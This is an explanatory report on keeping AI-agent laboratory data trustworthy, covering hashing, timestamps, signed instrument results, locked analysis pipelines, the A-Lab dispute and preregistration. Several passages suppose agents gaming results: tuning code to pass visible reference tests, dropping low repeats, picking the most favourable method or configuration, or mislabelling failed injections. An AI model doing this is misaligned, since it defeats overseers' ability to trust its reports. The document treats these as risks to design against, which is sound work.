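The study of language-model programs also used OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. A blockchain is a shared chain of records that many computers store and extend under common rules, so that no single owner can rewrite it. An OpenTimestamps proof does not depend on one authority protecting its key for decades, but it takes longer to complete because the hash has to be added to the blockchain first. The researchers left the study's proofs unfinished because completing them would have changed files that had already been hashed, so a reader has to finish the proofs on copies.

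Al-Mamun and Zhao (2020) argue in *SciChain* for a blockchain for scientific computing, because ordinary systems for recording the history of data cannot ensure that nobody has falsified the history. Their prototype had far lower overhead than the systems they compared it with. However, an outside timestamp would also reveal a falsified history, if the laboratory obtained the timestamp before the change.

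A blockchain therefore adds little for a single laboratory whose readers accept its timestamping authority. It can help when several institutions write to one record and none of them will let another run it, or when readers doubt that any authority will last as long as the data. It also gives everyone the same view of the record, which Certificate Transparency does not guarantee. But five universities could get most of these benefits by sending each other their Merkle roots every night.

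### In the detector, on the computer or at the archive

The value of a hash depends heavily on when the program calculates it, because it says nothing about changes made earlier.

| Where the program calculates the hash | What it protects | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| In the detector | The signal from the moment it becomes digital | The sample, the settings, the calibration and the detector's own software |
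| On the instrument's computer, as the file closes | The file during transfer and storage | All of the above, plus the path from the detector and any processing before the file closes |
| At the archive, on upload | The file during storage | All of the above, plus the time the file spent on the instrument's computer and in transfer folders |

Hashing in the detector protects the most, but the laboratory has to keep exactly what the detector hashed. An Orbitrap's RAW file, for example, holds a processed signal, so a hash of the original signal would not match it. The laboratory would have to store the much larger original signal as well, or hash the RAW file and trust the manufacturer's software that produced it.

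*Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) proposes hashing data inside electricity meters. A protected part of the processor builds a Merkle tree over the meter's critical data, and the meter sends the root to a server. This is much easier for meters, whose data is small and fixed, than for an imaging detector that produces 1 GB a second.

Hashing on the instrument's computer is probably the best compromise for most laboratories. It closes most of the gap between measurement and locking, and it needs no new hardware. However, the computer's administrator could change the hashing program, or change a file before the program hashes it.

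Hashing files at the archive is the easiest option to add. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, describe a notebook that people and language-model agents both use in a materials laboratory at Zhejiang University. When they audited it, 62% of the files in its database had no hash. In one study, the notebook listed a coating's hardness as 14.1 GPa, but rereading the stored file gave 8.97 GPa. The database did not hold enough information to tell whether the difference came from a changed file, a new version of the program that reads the file, or a different choice of measurement points. A hash from the time of the original entry would have shown whether the file had changed.

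The improved notebook calculates an MD5 hash for every upload. In two trials, agents attached 19 files, and all later matched their hashes. The agents took those files from an upload folder, so the stored hashes alone could not reveal a change made in that folder. Penkov and Shen checked for such changes in the trials by separately comparing the files with the originals.

They also looked at whether five other research-data platforms re-check the contents of stored files. eLabFTW does so on request, and openBIS has a consistency check. They found no such feature in RSpace, NOMAD or Chemotion. A stored hash is of little use if nobody compares it with the file, and the National Research Council recommends continuous comparison so that errors do not build up unnoticed.

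### Signing at capture in practice

Some cameras already sign pictures as they take them. Leica's M11-P, introduced in October 2023, attaches a signed record of origin under an industry standard called C2PA. Nikon added the feature to its Z6III in August 2025, but suspended the service and revoked the camera's certificates within weeks, after a photographer showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The signatures were mathematically valid, so the fault was in the camera's rules about what to sign. A laboratory signing service could likewise sign data that its instrument did not produce.

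Il Foglio's opinion piece *To rid ourselves of corrupt science, we need even more science* (2026) argues that laboratory instruments should sign each file on acquisition and that journals should ask for the fingerprint of the raw data behind each table. Investigators have often caught invented data by statistical traces, such as overly regular noise, but generative AI can produce data without those traces. The piece therefore recommends certifying real data at the source instead of trying to detect fakes later.

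This is a good argument, but signing only helps if readers come to expect it, because a forger can submit unsigned data. The piece also claims that raw data in regulated clinical research are already signed and time-stamped when the system creates them, but it names no system that does this. Under Part 11, an analyst's electronic approval of a report meets the signature rule without any cryptographic signature from the instrument.

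Alpay and Başaran have built a complete working record using graphics processors as the instruments. Their archive holds 240 observations, and each number in their paper is accompanied by the hash of the record behind it. A reader can check the whole archive offline with a short program. Graphics processors are an unusually easy case because the measuring device is itself a computer. A mass spectrometer with its manufacturer's closed software would be harder to fit into such a record.

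### The Lab Agent Protocol

*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Lab Agent Protocol, a standard way for agents to send requests to instruments and receive results. Version 0.1 (June 2026) is a specification that nobody has yet implemented.

Each instrument has a wrapper program, which need not contain a language model. After a measurement, the wrapper returns a signed result that must include units, an uncertainty model and a reference to the calibration. The result must also include the exact parameters and their hash, the start and end times, the instrument's firmware version and conditions such as the room temperature. For a large raw file, the result contains the file's location and SHA-256 hash instead of the file itself. If someone later replaces the file, its hash will not match the one in the signed result.

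The protocol also uses hashes to limit approvals. When a person approves a hazardous operation, the approval includes a hash of the exact parameters, the instrument and the type of operation. An agent approved to heat a sample to 100 °C can't use that approval to heat it to 200 °C. The wrapper also refuses to run a measurement if the instrument's calibration has expired.

However, the LAP specification includes no hash chain, trusted timestamp or outside log. A reader can check each result the laboratory supplies, but can't tell whether the laboratory later signed a different result for the same run or left one out. The times come from the laboratory's own clocks. A laboratory using LAP could fix this by putting each signed result into a Merkle tree and publishing the root.

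Zhu and colleagues also leave unclear whose key signs the result. They refer in one place to an instrument signature and in another to a signature by the laboratory authority, and their example uses the laboratory's identity. One key for the whole laboratory is easier to manage, but anyone who obtains it can sign for every instrument. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol can't constrain a compromised wrapper.

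### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the program hashed it, but the measurement may still be wrong. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large computer fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand returned incorrect results without reporting an error. Hashing would not detect such an error, so they add a separate test of the arithmetic.

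The test checks processors that multiply large tables of numbers. It multiplies the answer by random numbers and compares the result with a quicker calculation from the original tables. Rounding always causes a small discrepancy, so the test uses a tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴, set from measurements on the same device. When one bit in a correct answer was deliberately flipped, the discrepancy rose from 3.06 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.01 × 10⁻³, and the test rejected the answer. In an LC–MS laboratory, a reference sample of known concentration on every plate would provide a similar check.

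Even an accurate log may not describe what physically happened. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a command log showing that 100 microlitres were dispensed is weaker evidence than a balance, image or flow sensor that confirms the transfer. A laboratory should hash the balance reading along with the log, though a working sensor can still receive a false input.

The record may also be incomplete, because a run that never reached the hashing program leaves no gap in the chain unless the laboratory registered it first. Hashing a set of files together helps a little. The National Research Council gives the example of a town clerk who hands over ten marriage licences and attests that they are the only ones issued that day. One hash over all ten makes any later change to the set detectable, and one hash over the 96 files from a plate would do the same. But if the clerk left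 out an eleventh licence before hashing, the hash would still match.

Finally, the file may be labeled with the wrong sample. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) reports that microscopy facilities commonly keep the original files, times and instrument settings, while the history of each sample often stays with the person who brought it. A facility can therefore sign all its records without knowing which sample was imaged. LAP records each handover of a sample between instruments, but its designers note that it can't confirm that a technician loaded the right one. Barcodes and robots reduce such mistakes, and the barcode reading can go into the metadata before hashing.

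Hashes do catch one kind of mix-up, where the same file is saved as two different records. The National Research Council describes an archive in which report 493 turns out to be a second copy of report 492 because someone saved the wrong document. Two real measurements almost never produce identical files, since noise differs from run to run. If runs 1048 and 1049 have the same file hash, someone has probably copied one over the other.

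### Keys, old instruments and file conversion

Hashing takes little computing time or storage. An ordinary computer can hash several hundred megabytes a second, so a 50 MB file takes a fraction of a second. A laboratory with a hundred runs a day produces about 12 MB of hashes in ten years.

Managing the keys takes more work. A laboratory with 20 instruments and a key for each has to issue the keys, replace them when computers fail, revoke any that leak, and keep the public keys for as long as anyone may need to check the data. If a key leaks, its signatures remain credible only if trusted timestamps show they were made before the leak. Somebody also has to renew the timestamps before the timestamping authority's key or the hash function becomes unsafe. A research group with frequent staff changes may find it hard to keep this up for ten years, which is another reason to give the job to the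 institution.

Older instruments may depend on computers that can't run new software, sometimes because the manufacturer no longer supports them. The laboratory can place a small separate computer between the instrument and the network to hash each file as it arrives. Changes made on the old computer before the transfer would go unnoticed, so prompt transfer still matters.

Converting a file can break its checksum even when the data stay the same, because a hash is computed from the file's exact bytes. In the deposited archive of *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of software tools for agents that design genome edits, only 23 of 47 recorded checksums still matched their files. Of ten files that the paper cites, two failed to match, although their numbers were unchanged and only the line endings differed. Windows and Linux mark the end of a line of text with different bytes, and some programs convert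 between them automatically.

False alarms like these make real ones easier to miss. If half of all checks fail for harmless reasons, people will stop investigating failures. Laboratories should hash raw files before any conversion and store them without changing a single byte.

Many analysis programs can't read a manufacturer's format, so the laboratory often has to convert the file. It should keep the original, also hash the converted copy, and record both hashes with the converter's name and version. The second hash shows whether the copy has changed since conversion. To confirm that the copy came from the original, a reader has to rerun the same version of the converter on the original.

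## Analysis software the agent cannot change

A matching hash shows that run 1048's file is intact, but the ratio of 0.48 also depends on the software that processes the file. In a version-locked pipeline, the laboratory fixes the code, dependencies and configuration and identifies them by hash. The agent can run the pipeline but not edit it. The laboratory should also fix any reference data the software uses, because a change to any of these four parts can change the result.

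| Part | LC–MS example | A change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that draws the baseline and adds up the peak | A new baseline routine |
| Dependencies | The numerical libraries that the program calls | A library update that smooths the signal differently by default |
| Configuration | The time window in which the program looks for the product | A wider window that takes in a neighbouring peak |
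| Reference data | The calibration that converts a ratio into a yield | A recalculated calibration factor |

### Naming an exact version

Changes in dependencies are easy to overlook because installation programs often fetch the newest release of each library. A lock file prevents such changes by listing the exact version of every library, usually with a hash.

A container packages a program with its libraries and the parts of the operating system it needs. Its digest is a hash of the whole package. Most containers also have a readable tag, such as "peaks:2.1", but whoever manages the server that stores the containers can usually reassign the tag to a different container. Suppose a laboratory processes one plate in March, a developer fixes a bug in April and reuses the tag, and the laboratory processes a second plate in May. Both records would name version 2.1, even though the software had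 changed. Recording the digest as well would make the change visible.

A digest identifies a container but doesn't preserve it. If someone deletes the container, nobody can repeat the analysis, so the laboratory should keep a copy in its write-once store.

Workflow managers such as Galaxy, Snakemake and Nextflow run an analysis in order from an explicit list of steps, inputs and settings. The list can identify each software container by its digest. For run 1048, a full record would hold the hashes of the raw file, the configuration and the reference data, the container's digest, and the output. The pipeline should run under an account separate from the agent's, because an agent that could edit the list could swap in another container.

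### Fixed tools instead of new code

Agents often write new code for each analysis, which leaves no fixed software to lock. In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results can then vary. They used photoluminescence data, which record the light a material emits after a light source excites it. The task was to fit the emission peaks at each excitation power *P* and estimate the exponent *b* in *I* = *aP*ᵇ, where *I* is the peak's intensity.

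Researchers gave the same data and plain-language request to three commercial models, four times each, and to their own platform, FORTHought. In FORTHought, a model only selects a tool and fills in its parameters. The tool then carries out one researcher's usual procedure.

| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
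| Exponent *b* | 1.025 every time | 0.899 to 1.000 | 1.001 to 1.025 | About 0.24, from invalid fits |
| Largest spread in peak intensity | Under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | Not applicable |
| Average time per run | 34 s | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 found one emission peak in its first run and two in the others, and changed how it subtracted the background. Claude always found one peak, but usually the wrong one. Gemini skipped a unit conversion every time.

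This was a small test on one dataset, and newer models may do better. The comparison favoured FORTHought on accuracy because its tool already contained the researcher's procedure, while the commercial models had to guess it. Reusing a single model-written script that a person has checked would also remove most of the variation. The test is therefore better evidence for keeping the procedure fixed than for building a special tool.

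Adamidis and colleagues built the tool after asking the researcher 30 questions about her method, and seven of her answers contradicted their first version. It had fitted the wrong curve shape, for example, and measured a peak's area where she read its height. If they had locked that version, it would have repeated the same mistakes in every run. The corrected tool reproduced her exponent to within 0.02 and cut about two weeks of work to minutes.

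*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter check for analyses with several steps. In its "schema-gated" design, nothing runs unless the request names a versioned tool or workflow and the whole plan passes the checks of a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs a tool accepts. Checking the whole plan matters because steps that are valid individually can be invalid in combination. For instance, one step might load a dataset and the next might train a model on a column that the dataset doesn't have.

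Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from ten industrial research organisations. The experts wanted repeatable calculations but also the freedom to try alternatives in conversation. The researchers then had three families of language models score 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on both qualities. Only two systems scored at least 3.5 on both: OpenAI's tool calling, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate. Neither scored 5 on either quality.

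The models' scores largely agreed, but that could reflect shared errors. The interviewees also came through the professional network of Intellegens, the company where most of the researchers work. Strickland and colleagues have not yet tested their design, so the study is better evidence that scientists want both qualities than that schema gating can deliver them.

*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model only states what the user wants in a structured form. Ordinary code then builds the workflow, and people approve it before it runs. With either approach, a request could pass every schema check and still be a scientific mistake, such as integrating the wrong peak. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) separates structural validity, which a schema can check, from scientific validity, which requires domain knowledge and evidence.

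### How closely a rerun should match

Even a fixed tool may not produce identical files. Two of FORTHought's four output files were the same byte for byte, and a third differed by one digit in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient.

Adamidis and colleagues attribute the difference to floating-point arithmetic, in which the computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that divides a long sum among several processors may add the parts in a different order each time. A container doesn't prevent this because the hardware can still vary. For analyses that use random numbers, the laboratory should record the seed, the number that determines the random sequence.

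The same analysis software can give slightly different numbers on different computers, so comparing the hashes of two outputs would cause false alarms. It is better to check that the numbers agree within a tolerance. To set the tolerance, a laboratory can run one version of the software on the same reference files on all its computers, then allow slightly more than the largest difference. For a ratio near 0.48, the tolerance might be 0.00001.

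The measurement error, which was 0.02 in the earlier plate example, is too loose a tolerance. Random measurement error raises some wells' ratios and lowers others, while a software change can move them all in the same direction. A tolerance of 0.02 would accept a pipeline that raised every ratio from 0.48 to 0.50, or by about 4%.

Small rounding differences can also have large effects near a cutoff. Suppose the pipeline rejects peaks whose signal is less than ten times the noise. If one computer calculates 10.000001 and another 9.999999, the first will report a ratio of 0.48 and the second will report no peak. Someone should check such cases individually, because loosening the tolerance for the whole plate would hide real changes.

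A successful rerun shows only that the same software gives the same answer. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who study how well agents reproduce social science results, distinguish rerunning the original code from rewriting the analysis from its published description and from trying reasonable alternatives on the same data. Adamidis and colleagues tried one alternative, with a different curve shape and wavelength range, and got an exponent of 1.036, compared with the tool's 1.025. The difference is less than the fit's uncertainty of 0.027, which is better evidence for the exponent than four identical reruns.

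### What reviewers miss without running the code

Reruns are still useful because reviewers who read only the paper miss many errors, as Luo and colleagues' tests suggested. The largest trial so far took place on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). People chose the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods.

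In the last week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the papers and also reran experiments on the original data, which caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed, according to Times Higher Education.

Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that checking important review comments against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, or about half. It is unclear from the wording whether the reversed conclusions were the papers' or the reviewers'. The 156 cases all involved important criticisms, so the rate can't be applied to all 936 studies.

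Two AI judges gave a sample of the agents' papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for similar human preprints. These high scores are weak evidence that the code was correct, given how much text-only review missed. The study has not been peer reviewed and covered only computational research.

In a smaller comparison with a similar result, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that papers by three coding agents scored 0.42 to 0.86 points lower when reviewers also saw the code and other files. But the two reviews used different AI reviewers, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop.

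A locked pipeline makes such checks much easier, because a reviewer can obtain the exact software and run it on the original file. But if the software is wrong, every rerun will repeat the error.

### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

Robots at Berkeley's A-Lab mix and heat powders, then measure the products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of atoms in a crystal. Software that compares this pattern with those of candidate structures is used to determine whether the synthesis worked. In 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 with some human help.

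Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-analysed the diffraction data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of those:

- The fit between the calculated and measured patterns was very poor, in 18 cases.
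- The team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted, in 8.
- The predicted structure had its metal atoms in a regular order, but the data gave no evidence of that order and a disordered version was already known, in 24.
- The compound was already in a standard database, in 3.

The most common problem involves disordered crystals, in which two metals are mixed at random over the same set of positions instead of each having its own. A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures that contains no crystals with this kind of disorder.

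One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have produced an extra peak near 21.1 degrees if its atoms were ordered. The measured pattern had no such peak and fitted a well-known mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides. For a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the ordered and disordered structures have almost identical calculated patterns, so diffraction could hardly distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues thought the known, disordered compound more likely.

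Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied in *Nature* in 2026 with *Author Correction*, where they write that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The amended claim is 36 compounds from 57 targets.

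In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the point about novelty but still disagrees with Leeman and colleagues about how many compounds the software identified correctly. Leeman and colleagues were independent, but they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they acknowledge that this gave lower-quality data. The A-Lab team was re-examining its own work, though outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The correction's figure of 36 is therefore hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that every compound had the predicted atomic order.

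Even by the A-Lab team's own count, one in ten of the reported successes could not be supported by diffraction alone. If Leeman and colleagues are right, the software made the same kind of mistake in two-thirds of the full successes. Neither side suggests that anyone tampered with the measurements. Write-once storage, hashing and a locked pipeline would have preserved the diffraction patterns and reproduced the same conclusions.

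A different kind of measurement would be a better check. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends using independent assays and counting attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed materials separately.

More recent A-Lab work uses an analysis program called Dara, which ranks several possible combinations of crystal structures by how well they fit the pattern. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) used Dara on 1,035 samples and excluded 26 that the robots could not recover and nine with poor fits. Comparing alternatives addresses a central criticism of the 2023 work, that its analysis looked mainly for evidence that the target had formed. But Dara can't choose a structure that is missing from its list of candidates.

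### Changing a locked pipeline

A laboratory therefore needs a way to correct its software without letting the agent change it at will. Suppose an agent notices that version 2.1 of the LC–MS pipeline misses the edges of broad peaks. A sound procedure would be:

1. The agent edits a separate copy of the code and submits the change with its reasons.
2. An automatic service runs the old and new versions on fixed reference files with independently known answers. These should include blanks, overlapping peaks and cases that caused errors before. The agent should not see some of the files, or it could tune the software to pass.
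3. A reviewer who has no stake in the results examines the change and the test results, then approves or rejects it.
4. The laboratory issues version 2.2 with a new digest and records the approval as an amendment.
5. Results from version 2.1 keep that label and stay in the record.
6. The laboratory reprocesses all affected runs under both versions and reports any difference that matters to a conclusion.

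Reprocessing old runs with the new software version prevents a change in the software from being mistaken for an improvement in the chemistry. Suppose the old reaction conditions gave a ratio of 0.48 under version 2.1, and new conditions give 0.54 under version 2.2. If the old runs also give 0.54 under version 2.2, the new conditions made no difference. The agent should not choose which runs to reprocess, because it might select only those whose results would improve.

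AI reviewers can help with the third step. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) lists problems in data-analysis projects that AI reviewers raised but human reviewers did not, including code that did not match the stated model and calculations that silently gave wrong values. However, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that models trained on similar data make similar errors and rate their own outputs more favourably. It seems best to use a model from a different developer and leave the decision to a person.

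Every change needs testing, so the work accumulates. Adamidis and colleagues needed about an hour to write a tool and at most three half-hour interviews to learn a procedure. They found that validation took the most work, because the researcher had to run the tool on real data and find its mistakes.

### Choosing inputs and bypassing the pipeline

A locked pipeline can't correct an agent's choice of inputs. If the agent leaves out the repeat run with the lowest result, the pipeline will correctly average the rest. The laboratory can avoid this by having the pipeline process every registered run automatically, so the agent only reads the results.

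An agent may also be able to skew results through its choice of tools. *ChatSpatial* lets a language model select from validated tools for spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a tissue. The field has more than 60 computational methods. An agent that could try several valid methods could report only the most favourable result without changing any code. Fixing the method and its parameter values before anyone sees the data would limit this.

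The agent can also calculate a number in its own script and put it in the report. Banning such scripts would make discoveries harder, since people and agents often notice something new when they freely analyze a copy of the data. The laboratory can instead have the pipeline sign each result together with the hash of its raw file, and accept only signed results in the tables that support its claims. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a neuroimaging platform with part of this arrangement. The platform stores each run's outputs with a manifest (a list of the files) and checksums, and requires approval before a pipeline runs.

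### Drifting instruments and unexpected products

Locked software can give wrong results when the instrument changes. Suppose the product normally leaves the column at 4.0 minutes, and the pipeline measures the signal between 3.9 and 4.1 minutes. As the column ages, the peak moves to 4.1 minutes, so half of it falls outside the window. The product's measured area drops from 480 to 240, and the apparent yield halves. An agent might recognise the cause but be unable to change the window until a reviewer arrives in the morning. Otherwise, it may spend the night trying to fix a reaction that was working.

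The laboratory can reduce this drawback by locking a rule instead of a fixed window. The pipeline could find the internal standard's peak, move the product's window by the same amount, and stop for review if the shift exceeds 0.15 minutes. FORTHought's tool does something similar, moving its range of wavelengths to follow the emission peak as the excitation power changes. Without a limit on the shift, such a rule could follow a contaminant's peak.

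Unexpected products are harder to handle because the pipeline measures only the compounds on its list. If the reaction makes a different and more useful compound, the pipeline will correctly report a low yield of the expected one, and the agent may abandon the conditions that produced the useful one. To reduce this risk, the pipeline could also report what share of the signal matches no listed compound. If that share were high, say 35%, the agent or a chemist would examine a copy of the raw file. Any finding would remain exploratory until the laboratory had identified the compound and approved a version of the pipeline that measures it.

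## Processing parameters fixed before the data are seen

Version 2.2 of the LC–MS pipeline gives the same ratio whenever it processes the same file with the same settings, but somebody has to choose the settings. Suppose the pipeline offers three baselines, three integration windows and two outlier rules, and the laboratory can exclude failed injections by either of two criteria and average one, two or three repeats. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 ways to calculate one yield, and a chemist might defend any of them. The laboratory also decides, outside the software, when to stop measuring and which runs to report.

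Preregistration means recording these choices before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, an agent that can see all 108 yields could propose the configuration with the most flattering yield, and the laboratory would then lock it in.

### How selection inflates a result

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when no effect exists. If an agent runs 20 independent tests and no effect is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

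Reporting only the highest of several readings has a similar effect, as with the best of 96 identical wells. Suppose an agent takes ten independent readings of a weak peak whose true ratio is 0.48, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 13% of the true value. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 20%, above the true value, so a laboratory that reports only that reading will report about 0.58 on average.

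Real readings often share some of their error, for example when they come from the same badly prepared sample. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the expected value of the highest is

*μ* + 1.54 *σ* √(1 − *ρ*)

where *μ* is the true value and *σ* the standard deviation. The square root appears because a shared error moves all ten readings together and gives none of them an advantage.

| Correlation between readings | Average excess of the best of ten | Standard deviation of the mean of ten |
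|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 13% |

Ten integrations of the same file are usually highly correlated, so an agent gains less by choosing among them than if they were independent. But averaging them helps very little, because nearly all of them are wrong by the same amount. Correlation also reduces the chance of at least one false positive among the 20 tests, from 64% to about 42% when the correlation between the test statistics is 0.5.

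A flexible stopping rule has the same problem. If an agent tests the data after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, its false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test includes the data from earlier batches.

### A sample plan for the LC–MS example

The following plan tests whether new reaction conditions give a higher yield than the current ones.

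| Choice | Value fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Samples | Six wells with the new conditions and six with the current ones, measured in random order |
| Repeats | Two injections per well, averaged |
| Software | Pipeline version 2.2, identified by its digest |
| Integration window | 3.9 to 4.1 minutes, moved with the internal standard's peak by at most 0.15 minutes |
| Baseline | A straight line between the average signals at 3.75–3.80 and 4.20–4.25 minutes, moved by the same amount |
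| Weak peaks | A product peak below ten times the noise counts as a ratio of zero |
| Failed injections | An injection fails if the run aborts, the internal standard's area is outside 700–1,300, or its peak has moved by more than 0.15 minutes |
| Response to failure | Repeat the injection once; if it fails again, record the well as missing |
| Outliers | Keep every valid ratio, however high or low |
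| Stopping rule | Stop after the 24 planned injections and any permitted repeats; calculate no ratios before then |
| Criterion | Claim an improvement only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean ratios lies entirely above zero |
| Report | All 12 wells, all failed injections and the result, whatever it is; "inconclusive" if more than two wells are missing |

The failure rule depends on the run and the internal standard, not on the product. Otherwise an agent could call an injection failed because its yield was low. If the standard deviation across wells is 0.02, the confidence interval will extend about 0.026 on either side of the measured difference, so the experiment could easily detect a rise from 0.48 to 0.54, but probably not a rise to 0.49.

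A rule for repeating failed attempts works best if it is set before the first failure. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study of AI-written software tests, the researchers attempted one part of the experiment five times. Before the fifth attempt, they recorded that another failure would count as missing data, and they followed that rule when the attempt failed. This was much better than repeating the attempt until it succeeded, but they had already made four attempts without a limit.

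*A call for preregistration of in vitro research* argues for similar plans in laboratory biology. Without such a plan, researchers may add replicates, switch control groups or transform the data after seeing the results.

### Committing to a plan by hash

A laboratory may not want to publish its plan before the experiment, since the plan could reveal an unpublished reaction. It can publish a hash of the plan instead:

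1. The laboratory writes the plan in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash with a trusted timestamp.
3. It runs the experiment.
4. It publishes the original file with the results. Readers recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

The random number keeps the plan secret until the fourth step. Without it, a competitor who knew the rest of the plan could hash all 108 versions and see which one matched.

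The hash does not prove when the laboratory wrote the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of a language model tuned for longevity research, gives the hash of a plan and a freeze time of 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026. The researchers disclose that only their private repository records this time. A reader can use the hash to check a copy of the plan, but has to trust the researchers that the plan came before the results.

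A hash also does not show that anyone followed the plan. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) describes "binding drift", in which a person approves one plan and a later change to the settings makes the software run another. Having the software check the plan before each run fixes this. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, the command that launched the experiments would not start if the plan differed by even a single byte from the committed version.

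Editing a frozen plan changes its hash, so researchers have to record corrections separately. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of how to train safety classifiers, two frozen plans still begin with "Draft, not frozen" for this reason. The researchers put corrections in separate notes and labelled any analysis they added after seeing the results.

### Blind analysis in particle physics

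Preregistration requires analysts to choose their method before they see the data. In a blind analysis, they can examine much of the data while they develop the method, but the final result stays hidden until the method is fixed. Klein and Roodman write in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that this keeps experimenters from steering a result toward their preconceptions.

They call the evidence that such bias affected past measurements "at least circumstantial". The University of British Columbia's *Blind Analyses* describes physicists who were looking for a peak split in two. Their detector was so complex that they could always find a reason to discard a run, and in practice they decided whether to keep a run by whether it showed the split.

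The same source compares successive measurements of four particle properties. If the measurements had varied randomly around the eventual world averages, chi-squared, a standard measure of scatter, should have been about 82, but it was 249.7. Relative to the averages available when each measurement was made, it was 131.2, against an expected 83. The measurements were therefore closer to earlier results than to the values physicists later accepted. Either bias toward the expected answer or errors shared by successive experiments would explain this.

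Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes two common methods. Physicists can add a secret random offset to the number they are measuring, or they can leave the part of the data where a signal might appear unopened until they understand the background. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured how fast muons (heavier relatives of the electron) wobble in a magnetic field, hid the exact frequency of its clock. Without that frequency, no one could calculate the true rate. According to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*, two scientists from outside the collaboration set the frequency in March 2018 and were to be the only people who knew it while the experiment took data. Gizmodo reports that about 170 scientists later watched on a video call as someone opened the envelope containing the frequency.

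In the LC–MS example, a separate service could hide which wells had the new conditions. An agent could then inspect every peak and improve the baseline, but could not tell which changes favoured the new conditions. Multiplying all the ratios by one secret number would not hide the difference, because the new conditions would still look 12.5% better than the old ones.

Blinding is hard when the data contain the answer in more than one form, and *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) notes that such redundancy can trivially defeat it. An agent that chose the reaction conditions can already tell which wells are which, so a different agent without access to its records would have to develop the processing method.

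### Evidence from human researchers

Several comparisons have found fewer positive results among preregistered studies than among other studies. Scheel and colleagues found the largest gap, with positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary psychology papers. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) summarises their comparison. In a registered report, other scientists review the plan before the researchers collect any data. Two other comparisons, which mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistration, found smaller gaps. Positive results appeared in 64% of preregistered studies versus 79% of others in one comparison, and 48% versus 66% in the other.

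Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. They did not find a lower proportion of positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered group. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed.

*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found that in sports science, the results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of preregistered papers and 56% of others. The paper describes this association as negligible in size. For 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, the original plan contained either no hypothesis or a different one.

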